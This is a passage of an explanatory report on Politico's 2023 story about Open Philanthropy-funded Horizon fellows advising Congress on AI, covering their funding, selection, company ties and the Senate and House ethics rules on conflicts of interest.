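# Politico's October 2023 article on Open Philanthropy-funded Horizon fellows in Washington

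## What did Politico report, and why does Congress use staff paid by outsiders?

On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon, a reporter on technology lobbying. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to leading AI companies, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He wrote that these specialists had close ties to a network that was pressing policymakers to worry about catastrophic dangers from future AI systems, and that critics feared this would draw attention away from rules for the systems already in use.

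The specialists were fellows, people who work full time in a government office or think tank for a fixed term while an outside body pays them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began work in 2022, paid these fellows. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the programme in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). New fellows train part time for about ten weeks in how policy is made. They then talk to possible host offices, and if a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work there. Most fellows have a background in AI or biotechnology.

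Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, started the fellowship and was its first funder. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is one of the main funders of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. Some effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare. Others prioritize catastrophic risks, including the risk that advanced AI escapes human control, and their focus on these risks made the fellowship newsworthy.

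### The Senate in the autumn of 2023

Bordelon's article appeared while senators were working out what to put in an American AI law. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had opened the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which senators heard from technology executives, researchers and advocates. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, helped him lead the effort. Critics had already complained that lawmakers were taking advice largely from executives who stood to profit, as Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in Fortune four days after the Politico article.

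Two other senators, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, made a more concrete proposal on 8 September, when they announced a framework for AI legislation. A law blog post from that month, Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), summarised it. The framework was an outline without statutory text, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. Its first item would require companies to obtain a government licence before developing advanced AI models. An independent oversight body would issue the licences, and developers would have to manage risks and submit to audits, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals. The remaining items covered legal liability for harms such as privacy violations and deepfakes, limits on exports to adversaries, transparency,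 and protection for consumers and children. Those are mostly present-day concerns, so the framework does not belong entirely to either side of the dispute over long-term and current risks.

### Where the fellows worked

Summaries of the article by Lazzaro and by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation agree on the government hosts that Bordelon named, and the Daily Caller's version adds two think tanks:

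- in the Senate, the offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal;
- among committees, House Science and Senate Commerce, which both have a hand in AI rules;
- in the executive branch, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State;
- outside government, the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

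All three of Schumer's partners on AI had a Horizon fellow, and so did Blumenthal, the senator behind the licensing proposal. Blumenthal's fellow came to Congress directly from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Bordelon's list combines current and former fellows at the agencies and committees, so it does not show how many were at work at any one time. Not everyone on it worked on AI. Young's fellow dealt with biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks and biological attacks. Open Philanthropy's published roster for the first class, which started in the summer of 2022, lists ten fellows who specialised in AI and five in biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to the executive branch and only two to Congress, one to Heinrich's office and the other to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The Defense Department's fellow in that class was a biosecurity specialist, while the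 one at Homeland Security worked on AI in its cybersecurity agency. Heinrich's fellow had come from the chipmaker Nvidia, which suggests that OpenAI was not the only company with a former employee in the programme.

### Four claims in one article

Bordelon's reporting combined several accusations that a reader can easily run together, though evidence for one of them does little to prove another.

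Open Philanthropy had listed the first class of fellows by name, with their host offices, on its website. Yet other journalists amplified the accusation of hidden funding more than any other. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". It remains unclear how plainly anyone told the lawmakers' constituents, or the people lobbying those offices, who was paying the fellows.

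Another concern is conflict of interest, which arises when someone's public duties involve matters in which they, or whoever pays them, have a stake. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and it and Moskovitz had several connections to Anthropic, another leading AI company. Fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded were advising the people who might regulate both companies. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has argued that it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

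Bordelon also claimed that the network was persuading Washington to concentrate on long-term risk, meaning catastrophic or extinction-level harm from future AI, and so to neglect discrimination, surveillance and other harms from systems already in use. This claim doesn't depend on anyone standing to make money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and one of the network's main critics in the article, asked what the predictions of catastrophe were based on and how likely they were to come true.

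Finally, Bordelon reported the suspicion that the network's favoured rules would help the leading AI companies. Licensing, for example, may benefit a company that already has a licence if newcomers find one hard to get. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that rules for the most capable models would instead impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not affect start-ups and independent researchers. Venkatasubramanian answered that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. Both may be partly right, because a licence can cost its holder a good deal and still keep rivals out. Which effect is larger depends on where the law sets the threshold.

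Later coverage does not indicate that Politico corrected any of this. The Washington Examiner's 2025 follow-up, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, repeated the conflict-of-interest criticism alongside Horizon's denial and mentioned no correction. This is only weak evidence that Politico made none, because news outlets sometimes amend a page without much notice.

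### The think tanks

The "network" in the headline included more than fellows. Open Philanthropy also gave money directly to research organisations that advise the government, and these grants were much larger than the fellowship. It spent almost $3 million on the first class of fellows, while RAND alone received $16 million in 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records the first $5.5 million, given in April. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The other $10.5 million came in October, the month of Bordelon's article. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had discretion over both gifts and used part of each for a technology policy training programme.

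Open Philanthropy also backed the launch of CSET, with Matheny as the centre's first head (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). The grant was $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. A further $38.9 million followed in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million and its total funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, and it named Open Philanthropy as its main funder. Bordelon's account of the network also included the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported too.

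The organizations were connected through people as well as funding. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, investigated the first grant to CSET and recommended both gifts to RAND. Zwetsloot worked at CSET before founding Horizon, and CSET hosted one of the first fellows. Open Philanthropy was paying for that fellow and providing most of CSET's funding.

Congressional fellows and think tanks work differently and should be judged by different tests. A fellow in a Senate office drafts memos that the public never sees, for a senator who can ignore them, while a think tank argues publicly under its own name, where opponents can answer. In June 2023, for instance, the executive director of CSET, a think tank that depended on Open Philanthropy, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency to check how people use AI and "to license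 AI software". CSET later quoted this testimony in its response to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and offered its database of AI incidents as a starting point for deciding which harms a licence should cover.

In response to suspicion about its donors, Horizon says it takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes.

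### Why Congress accepts the help

Congressional offices want the fellows because they have few technical experts of their own. As early as 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett told colleagues that Congress had "no source of independent scientific wisdom and advice" and had to rely on testimony from the scientists who would spend the money it approved. Congress responded in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment, its own agency for studying the likely effects of new technologies. Over two decades the agency produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

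In 1995 a Congress intent on shrinking government stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Critics said that the agency was slow and duplicated work that others could do, and some thought its reports were biased. It closed on 29 September 1995 with 143 full-time staff (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). Congress never repealed the law that set it up, so reviving it would take only an appropriation. The House included $6 million for that purpose in its version of the 2020 budget, but the final act included nothing. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, took over some of the work. It completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and then opened a science and technology team.

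The shortage goes beyond one lost agency. Noveck (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, told a House subcommittee that committee staffs are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that the expert agencies serving Congress have shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. In a 2016 survey that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has used to argue for more expertise, 81 percent of senior congressional staffers called access to good nonpartisan policy expertise "very important", but 24 percent were "very satisfied" with the access they had. A fellowship gives such an office a full-time specialist whose salary it does not have to pay.

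Outside organisations placed fellows in Congress long before Horizon did. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work there since 1973, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation has long done the same with health professionals. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, modelled TechCongress on the health programme about a decade ago. "I found myself increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up," he told Roll Call in 2026. By the end of 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows TechCongress had placed had become congressional staffers, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of that year's recruits took charge of AI and export controls for Senator Cynthia Lummis. Defenders of the Horizon programme can point out that private money has given Congress some lasting expertise, and critics that a funder's choice of fellows can matter long after the funding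 stops.

Three years after Bordelon's article, Congress still relies on such programmes. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announced 15 more technologists for House and Senate offices in 2026, with AI among their subjects. Horizon is also recruiting, with salaries from $78,000 for junior fellows to more than $190,000 for senior ones, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, from the middle of 2026, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation described staffers who arrive with no more direction than that their boss wants to do something on AI. His think tank runs an AI fellowship for such staffers and has hosted Horizon fellows. Staff who lack the knowledge to judge for themselves rely on company briefings, and the companies have large lobbying budgets.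 Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Google spent $16.5 million.

Even the people who run the fellowships regard them as a stopgap. Moore says the expertise "needs to live in-house", and Zwetsloot says government needs it permanently and on a scale no fellowship can supply. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks privately funded fellowships do more harm than good, asked Transformer why Congress borrows this talent "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Money is part of the reason, though the sums are tiny in a federal budget. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, and by one estimate a modern equivalent would cost close to $100 million. Voters also tend to assume that Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to campaign for more.

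## Who paid for the fellows, and who chose them?

Moskovitz and Tuna launched Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune, and Open Philanthropy began as the vehicle for their giving, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### The first class

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for that year's fellows. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* also lists this sum, which is about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, though part of it paid for running the programme.

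The class had two fellows in Congress, two at the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and one at the Department of Health and Human Services, who helped run the free Covid test and mask programme. The other ten worked outside government. Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Health Security took two each. CSET, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, took one each.

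Horizon did not pay this class in 2022. Open Philanthropy planned, in its 2021 call for applicants, to pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mainly on what the host wanted. Horizon had two employees in 2022 and spent $222,005 that year, according to the tax data in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, far too little for 15 salaries. Bordelon's description of Open Philanthropy as "acting through" Horizon fits 2023, but in the programme's first year Open Philanthropy's link to the fellows was more direct.

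### Horizon's accounts

Horizon's tax returns give the following totals.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,807,526 |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,895,280 |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $20,024,961 |

All of Horizon's 2022 revenue appears to have come from funders tied to Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures for general support and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a sister organisation. The two gifts add up to exactly Horizon's revenue for the year. Grantable dates the larger gift to 2023, but Horizon already held $11.8 million in cash on 31 December 2022.

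When Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer. By a rough estimate from the filings, those two gifts make up 75 percent of everything donors had given Horizon by the end of 2023. The true share may be higher, because most of the $3.9 million that Horizon raised in 2023 has no clearly identified donor. The named donors gave little. The Guardian of Angels Foundation, for example, gave $125,000, and the Maurice Amado Foundation gave $10,000. In October 2023, then, Horizon depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, its first funder, whose money could have covered that year's spending more than twice over.

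Grantable also lists $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, but the other two gifts already account for Horizon's revenue that year. Horizon received less than $6.45 million in donations in all of 2023. Some of the money has probably been counted twice, since Grantable's total of $30.1 million in grants for 2022 to 2024 exceeds Horizon's entire reported revenue for those years.

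Good Ventures no longer appears among Horizon's listed donors in 2024. The largest that year are National Philanthropic Trust, which gave $7.5 million, and Vanguard Charitable, which gave $3.4 million. Both run donor-advised funds, accounts that people pay into for an immediate tax deduction and later direct to charities of their choice. The recipient's public filings show the organisation that runs the account, not the person who put money into it. Together with a smaller gift from a third such organisation, this money made up about 86 percent of Horizon's 2024 revenue. The filings don't show whether Horizon may have found new donors or people close to Good Ventures may have given through these accounts.

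Some of the newer support also came from the effective altruism movement. Giving What We Can gave $104,741 in 2024. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended Horizon to its donors after interviewing several fellows and people in the policy world. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge praised Horizon's record of placing every fellow. Other donors, including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which gave $75,000, have no obvious tie to effective altruism.

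In 2023 Horizon also gave fellowship grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. This suggests that partner organisations handled some fellows' pay. If so, the money for their salaries would have gone from Good Ventures to Horizon, then to a partner, and then to the fellows in government offices. By 2024 Horizon's grants to others had fallen to $147,000, and its tax return listed one fellow among its paid staff, at $120,956, according to Grantable.

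### From application to renewal

Applications for the first class closed on 15 September 2021. Open Philanthropy wanted people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies who were considering careers in US policy. Applicants did not need policy experience. They sent a CV, essays and a short statement of motivation, and outside advisers helped evaluate the applications.

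It is unclear who made the final choice. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Bordelon that the people who later founded Horizon first ran the fellowship as consultants, and that even then his organisation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." Yet Open Philanthropy issued the call for applications in its own name and told applicants that outside advisers would "help us review" their applications. Both accounts can be true if the consultants reviewed the applications. Even so, Open Philanthropy published the criteria, which shaped who applied.

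The denials look weakest on the selection criteria. Levine and Zwetsloot both said that nobody screened candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that described the programme as open to candidates who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-run effects of technology. The document also described ideological diversity as valuable and said that candidates were not expected to hold any particular worldview. By the time Bordelon wrote, Horizon's web page about the fellowship no longer had the line about shared interests.

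Someone can share a funder's interest in catastrophic risk and still conclude that the risk is small, and a programme on AI and biosecurity has to choose people who care about those subjects. But a call for people who share a funder's interests will attract many who also share its opinions, even if the programme rejects no sceptics. The documents therefore support the claim that the programme recruited from a sympathetic pool, but they do not show that it tested applicants' beliefs.

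Horizon now advertises more widely. The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice appeared on an effective altruism website, while the following year's went to university careers offices, including the one at Rutgers University. According to the Binghamton University notice, Horizon currently selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. It asks for demonstrated expertise in a technology, and the notice does not require applicants to share a donor's interests.

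In 2022, fellows bound for agencies and think tanks had eight weeks of part-time classes, about seven hours a week, and a weekend in Washington. Those bound for Congress trained full time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organisation. The published course outline covers memo writing, policy analysis and how government works. But whoever runs the course chooses the speakers and readings, and these could emphasise some risks over others. Zwetsloot says Horizon does not teach policy positions.

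Fellows and host offices choose each other. In the first year, candidates for agencies and think tanks had two months to find a host, and candidates for Congress had three weeks. Horizon's staff helped candidates draw up a shortlist, introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews. Anyone who didn't find a host in time left the programme. The process is much the same now, and most fellows receive several offers. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Nothing in the published procedure contradicts him, although an introduction from Horizon must help.

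Hosts usually want more fellows than they can get. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress received seven placement offers for each of its fellows the year before, and that 100 offices were interested in 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019. When nearly everyone selected finds a place, choosing the fellows matters more than matching them with hosts. A senator can turn down a candidate but sees only candidates someone else has already picked.

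Once the placement starts, the host directs the work. A spokesperson for Heinrich said that his fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee gave a similar account of its own fellow. Horizon offers mentoring and, according to Zwetsloot, checks in occasionally about career support.

Open Philanthropy had a more explicit role in renewals. Under the 2021 rules, most fellows could stay for a second year only if the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all agreed. The funder could therefore refuse a second year even if a Senate office wanted to keep its fellow, though no published account describes it doing so. In October 2023, when Horizon was already a separate nonprofit, Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent since the first grant. He said the figure was "in flux" and depended on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend. Open Philanthropy was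 apparently still paying for extensions, though Levine described the decision as one for fellows and hosts. In its notices for the 2027 class, Horizon offers up to two years and does not mention any donor's consent.

Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and the 2027 class will earn $130,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023 that he did not want to pay so much that Horizon attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

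### "Effectively created" and "independent"

Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, and Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently. Zwetsloot's interview with the Chronicle six weeks later helps judge both statements.

By his account, the idea was his own. While recruiting for CSET, he met people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy, and he had few programmes to send them to. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity for one, so Open Philanthropy, which he knew through CSET, agreed to incubate the project on a trial basis while he ran it. The plan was always to set up a separate organisation with several donors. After one cycle, Open Philanthropy gave Horizon launch grants, and Horizon then also had to raise money elsewhere.

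"Effectively created" fairly describes Open Philanthropy's financial and institutional role. Open Philanthropy lent the programme its name, paid the first class and then supplied all of Horizon's recorded revenue for 2022. But the phrase understates Zwetsloot's role, because he proposed the programme and says he ran it from the start.

Calling Horizon "independent" is accurate in law and, as far as the records show, in daily management. Horizon has its own board, and Good Ventures gave its $11.8 million as unrestricted general support, without the conditions a funder usually attaches when it wants to control a project. But in Horizon's first year, its board had only three voting members: Zwetsloot, his co-founder Joan Gass, and Helen Toner of CSET, who also sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Horizon's tax return listed only one of the three as independent. By 2024, four other people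 served alongside the founders as officers or directors.

The harder problem is financial, because an organisation that gets three quarters of its donations from one source has a reason to keep that source happy, even if nobody gives an order. Horizon's rule against donors who want specific policy outcomes only partly deals with this. Open Philanthropy said openly in the 2021 call that it wanted to bring people interested in its priority areas into government. A donor with that broader aim passes Horizon's test and can still affect what Washington pays attention to. Horizon is now better placed to resist pressure, since at the end of 2024 it held enough money to cover nearly four years of spending at that year's rate.

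### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies shifted the question from the donor's priorities to financial interests. Bordelon listed several of these connections, some more serious than others.

The ties to OpenAI were old and mostly not financial interests. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded and ran. The investment gave Moskovitz no stake in OpenAI. The next year Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Levine said the grant supported work on AI safety and bought no equity. It did come with access to OpenAI, where Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, served on the board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Adam D'Angelo was a director of both Asana and OpenAI when Bordelon wrote. Zwetsloot had once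 worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months.

Anthropic is the stronger case because Moskovitz owned part of it, having joined a $124 million investment round in 2021. Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance grants, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Bordelon also reported that Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once roomed with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

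Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from the investment would go back into his philanthropy, and that he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety of advanced AI. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and called the suggestion that money motivated the funders or their grantees "misguided." These replies answer the charge of personal greed better than the charge of divided loyalty. A donor who gives away all his profit may still want the company to do well, because he believes in it and because its success would pay for more grants.

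Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024. A trust designed to keep the company to its mission now controls that board. The trust added a Harvard astrophysicist in October 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Fortune reported in February 2025 that Karnofsky had taken a job at Anthropic.

The stake has grown greatly in value. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That day the New York Times reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduced much of the Times story and revealed that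 Moskovitz had been a board observer, who attends meetings but has no vote. The transfer goes further than his 2023 pledge. But Levine, speaking for the couple, declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check where the proceeds go. In October 2023, when the fellows were working in the Senate, the couple still held the shares themselves.

Moskovitz has since become a critic of Anthropic. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Readers can no longer assume that Moskovitz's grantees want what Anthropic wants, but this is weak evidence about the grantees' aims in 2023, when relations were closer.

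Anthropic's wealth may also change who pays for fellowships. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and many employees can donate most of theirs from spring 2027. Horizon says it takes no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a fundraising website. A gift from an Anthropic employee would probably not count as corporate, and the public tax filings would not name the employee if the gift came through a donor-advised fund.

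## Was the arrangement legal, and was it a conflict of interest?

Bordelon addressed the fellowships' legal basis in one sentence of *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, writing that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government." This is right for federal agencies, subject to some conditions, but appears to be wrong for Capitol Hill. That doesn't make the congressional fellowships illegal, because the House and Senate have their own rules for them.

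### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Under the Act, an outside employer can temporarily assign someone to a "Federal agency". The U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees* defines that term to cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a short list of legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not include congressional committees or the offices of senators and representatives.

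The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the list. As of June 2026, its regulation in the eCFR, *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), repeated the list and added no congressional offices. OPM could have made a separate decision outside the regulation, but a senator's personal staff would be an odd addition to a list of bodies like the Library of Congress.

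Cui, Ho and colleagues explain in *Governing by Assignment* (2024) that Congress originally passed the Act to strengthen state and local governments, partly by lending them federal staff. A 1978 law opened the programme to some nonprofits, and agencies now use it mostly to bring in outside experts. By 2022 people on these assignments filled about one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation.

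A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to offer professional advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency that wants the assignee checks this using the nonprofit's founding documents and proof of its tax status. Horizon has a plausible claim to qualify because it trains people for government work. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more.

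The assignee must also have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in what the regulation calls a "career position". Horizon recruits people in order to place them elsewhere, and its ten-week training is too short for a new fellow to meet this requirement just by completing it. Bordelon did not report how the fellows at Defense, Homeland Security and State met the requirement, or whether they entered government by another route.

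Nine months before Bordelon's article, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, began a review of how agencies were using the Act. In a letter to the energy secretary, Grassley (2023) cited Politico's reporting that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was helping to pay more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration. Schmidt's organisation, Schmidt Futures, was a company and reportedly could not fund these positions directly, so it gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that paid the fellows. Schmidt also had investments in several AI companies.

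Grassley asked for a list of everyone working at the department under the Act, the written agreement for each assignment, and an explanation of how the department handled conflicts of interest. He sent similar letters to ten departments, agencies and offices in all, according to *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a notice from the social science advocacy group COSSA.

In Open Philanthropy's arrangement, as in Schmidt's, a technology billionaire's money reached government staff through a nonprofit. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon it was "the same playbook". The two networks also overlapped, because Horizon helped fund fellowships at the Federation of American Scientists. Cui and colleagues consider the scrutiny of such assignments "both warranted and confused". They point out that agencies use the Act both to fill senior leadership positions and to borrow a statistician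 for one project, and that these uses raise very different concerns. They add that federal ethics laws apply to assignees much as they do to ordinary employees.

### The rules in Congress

Both chambers of Congress prohibit "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money or services that support official work, but make an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. In 1977 a House commission concluded that private parties should never pay for the House's official business and that a "wall" should separate official from unofficial funds, according to a 1990 letter in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022).

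The Senate's ban is Rule 38. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is primarily educational or primarily a way of getting the office's work done. The usual defence of fellowships, that Congress needs the expertise, fits poorly with a primarily educational purpose. Open Philanthropy advertised that its fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation", which is staff work. People can learn a great deal by drafting a bill, but the senator who judges the fellowship's purpose also gets the free help, so the educational test probably excludes very little.

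Rule 41 also requires a fellow who works full time for more than 90 days to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If a fellow with outside pay stays longer than four weeks, the supervisor must publicly report the source and amount of that pay at the start, every quarter and at the end. These rules apply to Horizon's fellows because the Senate Ethics Committee's guide for office administrators (2021) defines "fellow" to include someone on a fellowship sponsored by a foundation.

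Better-paid fellows must also disclose their own finances. The salary threshold rose from $132,552 in 2021 to $150,160 by 2025. Most Horizon fellows earned well below the threshold in 2023, so the Senate would not have required them to list any shares they owned in an AI company.

The Senate Ethics Committee rule most relevant to Bordelon's story bars fellows from working on issues related to their funder's interest, but the committee words it in two ways on the same page. One version covers fellows whose money comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry." The other covers any fellowship with an outside funder, regardless of how many others contribute. Fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict.

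The House applies a different test. Its Ethics Committee says an office should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsoring organisation, apart from what the fellow learns. In the committee's example, a scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee while a drug company pays her salary, as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

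The House test is therefore whether the sponsor gains, while the Senate test is whether the subject is related to the sponsor's interests. If Levine is right that strict rules would cost Anthropic money, that would help a fellow in the House but not one in the Senate, because a law that burdens a company is as closely related to its interests as one that benefits it.

The House manual does not require reports on outside pay, as the Senate does. The sponsor need only be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. The committee concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against fellows, who are not House employees. It can, however, act against the members they work for. In the mid-1990s it found that one member's use of a volunteer as an "informal advisor" broke its guidelines, because the volunteer did not belong to a clearly defined educational programme.

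### A Horizon fellow who works on licensing

Suppose a senator asked a Horizon fellow in October 2023 to help write a bill requiring licences for advanced AI. Whether the rules allow this depends on who counts as the funder and what counts as an interest.

Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003), when an umbrella organisation runs a fellowship, the committee looks at "each source of funds" behind the fellow's pay. Horizon's own interests count because it pays the salary, but Horizon says it takes no policy positions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures funded Horizon, and were themselves funded by Moskovitz and Tuna. The manual does not specify how far back an office should trace the money. Horizon could argue that an unrestricted gift becomes Horizon's own money once it arrives, though that would defeat much of the purpose of looking past the umbrella organisation.

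It is also debatable whether Horizon had a "single" funder. Roughly three quarters of its donations came from Open Philanthropy's side, which most people would count as "primarily". A charitable foundation is not literally a company, an individual or an industry, but the manual's example suggests that this doesn't matter. In it, a foundation pays for a professor's Senate fellowship "in whole or in part", and the professor may have to stay out of matters affecting the foundation's interests. On that reading, even minority funding can limit what a fellow does.

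The hardest question is whether a philanthropy's policy aims count as an "interest" or only a financial stake does. Moskovitz had a financial stake through his Anthropic shares, since a licensing law would affect the company. His foundation stood to gain indirectly because he had pledged any returns from them to his philanthropy.

If policy aims count, the conflict is much easier to see, because Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to do more about catastrophic AI risk. The manual says that most organisations have "identifiable legislative interests". This wording seems to include more than financial interests, since a charity can care about a bill that will never earn it money.

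The possible readings lead to different answers:

| Who counts as the funder | If only a financial stake counts | If policy aims count too |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon alone | The fellow may work on licensing | The fellow may work on licensing, if Horizon has no policy aims |
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | Unclear, because they owned no Anthropic shares but expected the proceeds | The fellow should stay off licensing |
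| Moskovitz and Tuna | The fellow should stay off licensing | The fellow should stay off licensing |

The manual's wording favours the stricter readings, because it directs offices to look past the umbrella organisation and its example involves a foundation. A cautious senator would have given the fellow other work or asked the Ethics Committee first, as the manual advises. The committee judges each fellowship on its facts and could have approved the assignment.

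If the rule were read so strictly that every policy aim counted, a health foundation could not send a doctor to the Senate to work on health policy, and many long-standing fellowships would make little sense. But a senator could still distinguish between a foundation's general subject and a particular bill its grantees are promoting.

Bordelon did not report that any fellow, host office or funder had broken a rule. He also did not establish that any Horizon fellow in the Senate had worked on licensing.

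### Stretton's and Skaggs's objections

Stretton told Bordelon that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress," he said, and he called that a conflict of interest. He did not base his objection on a technical reading of the rules.

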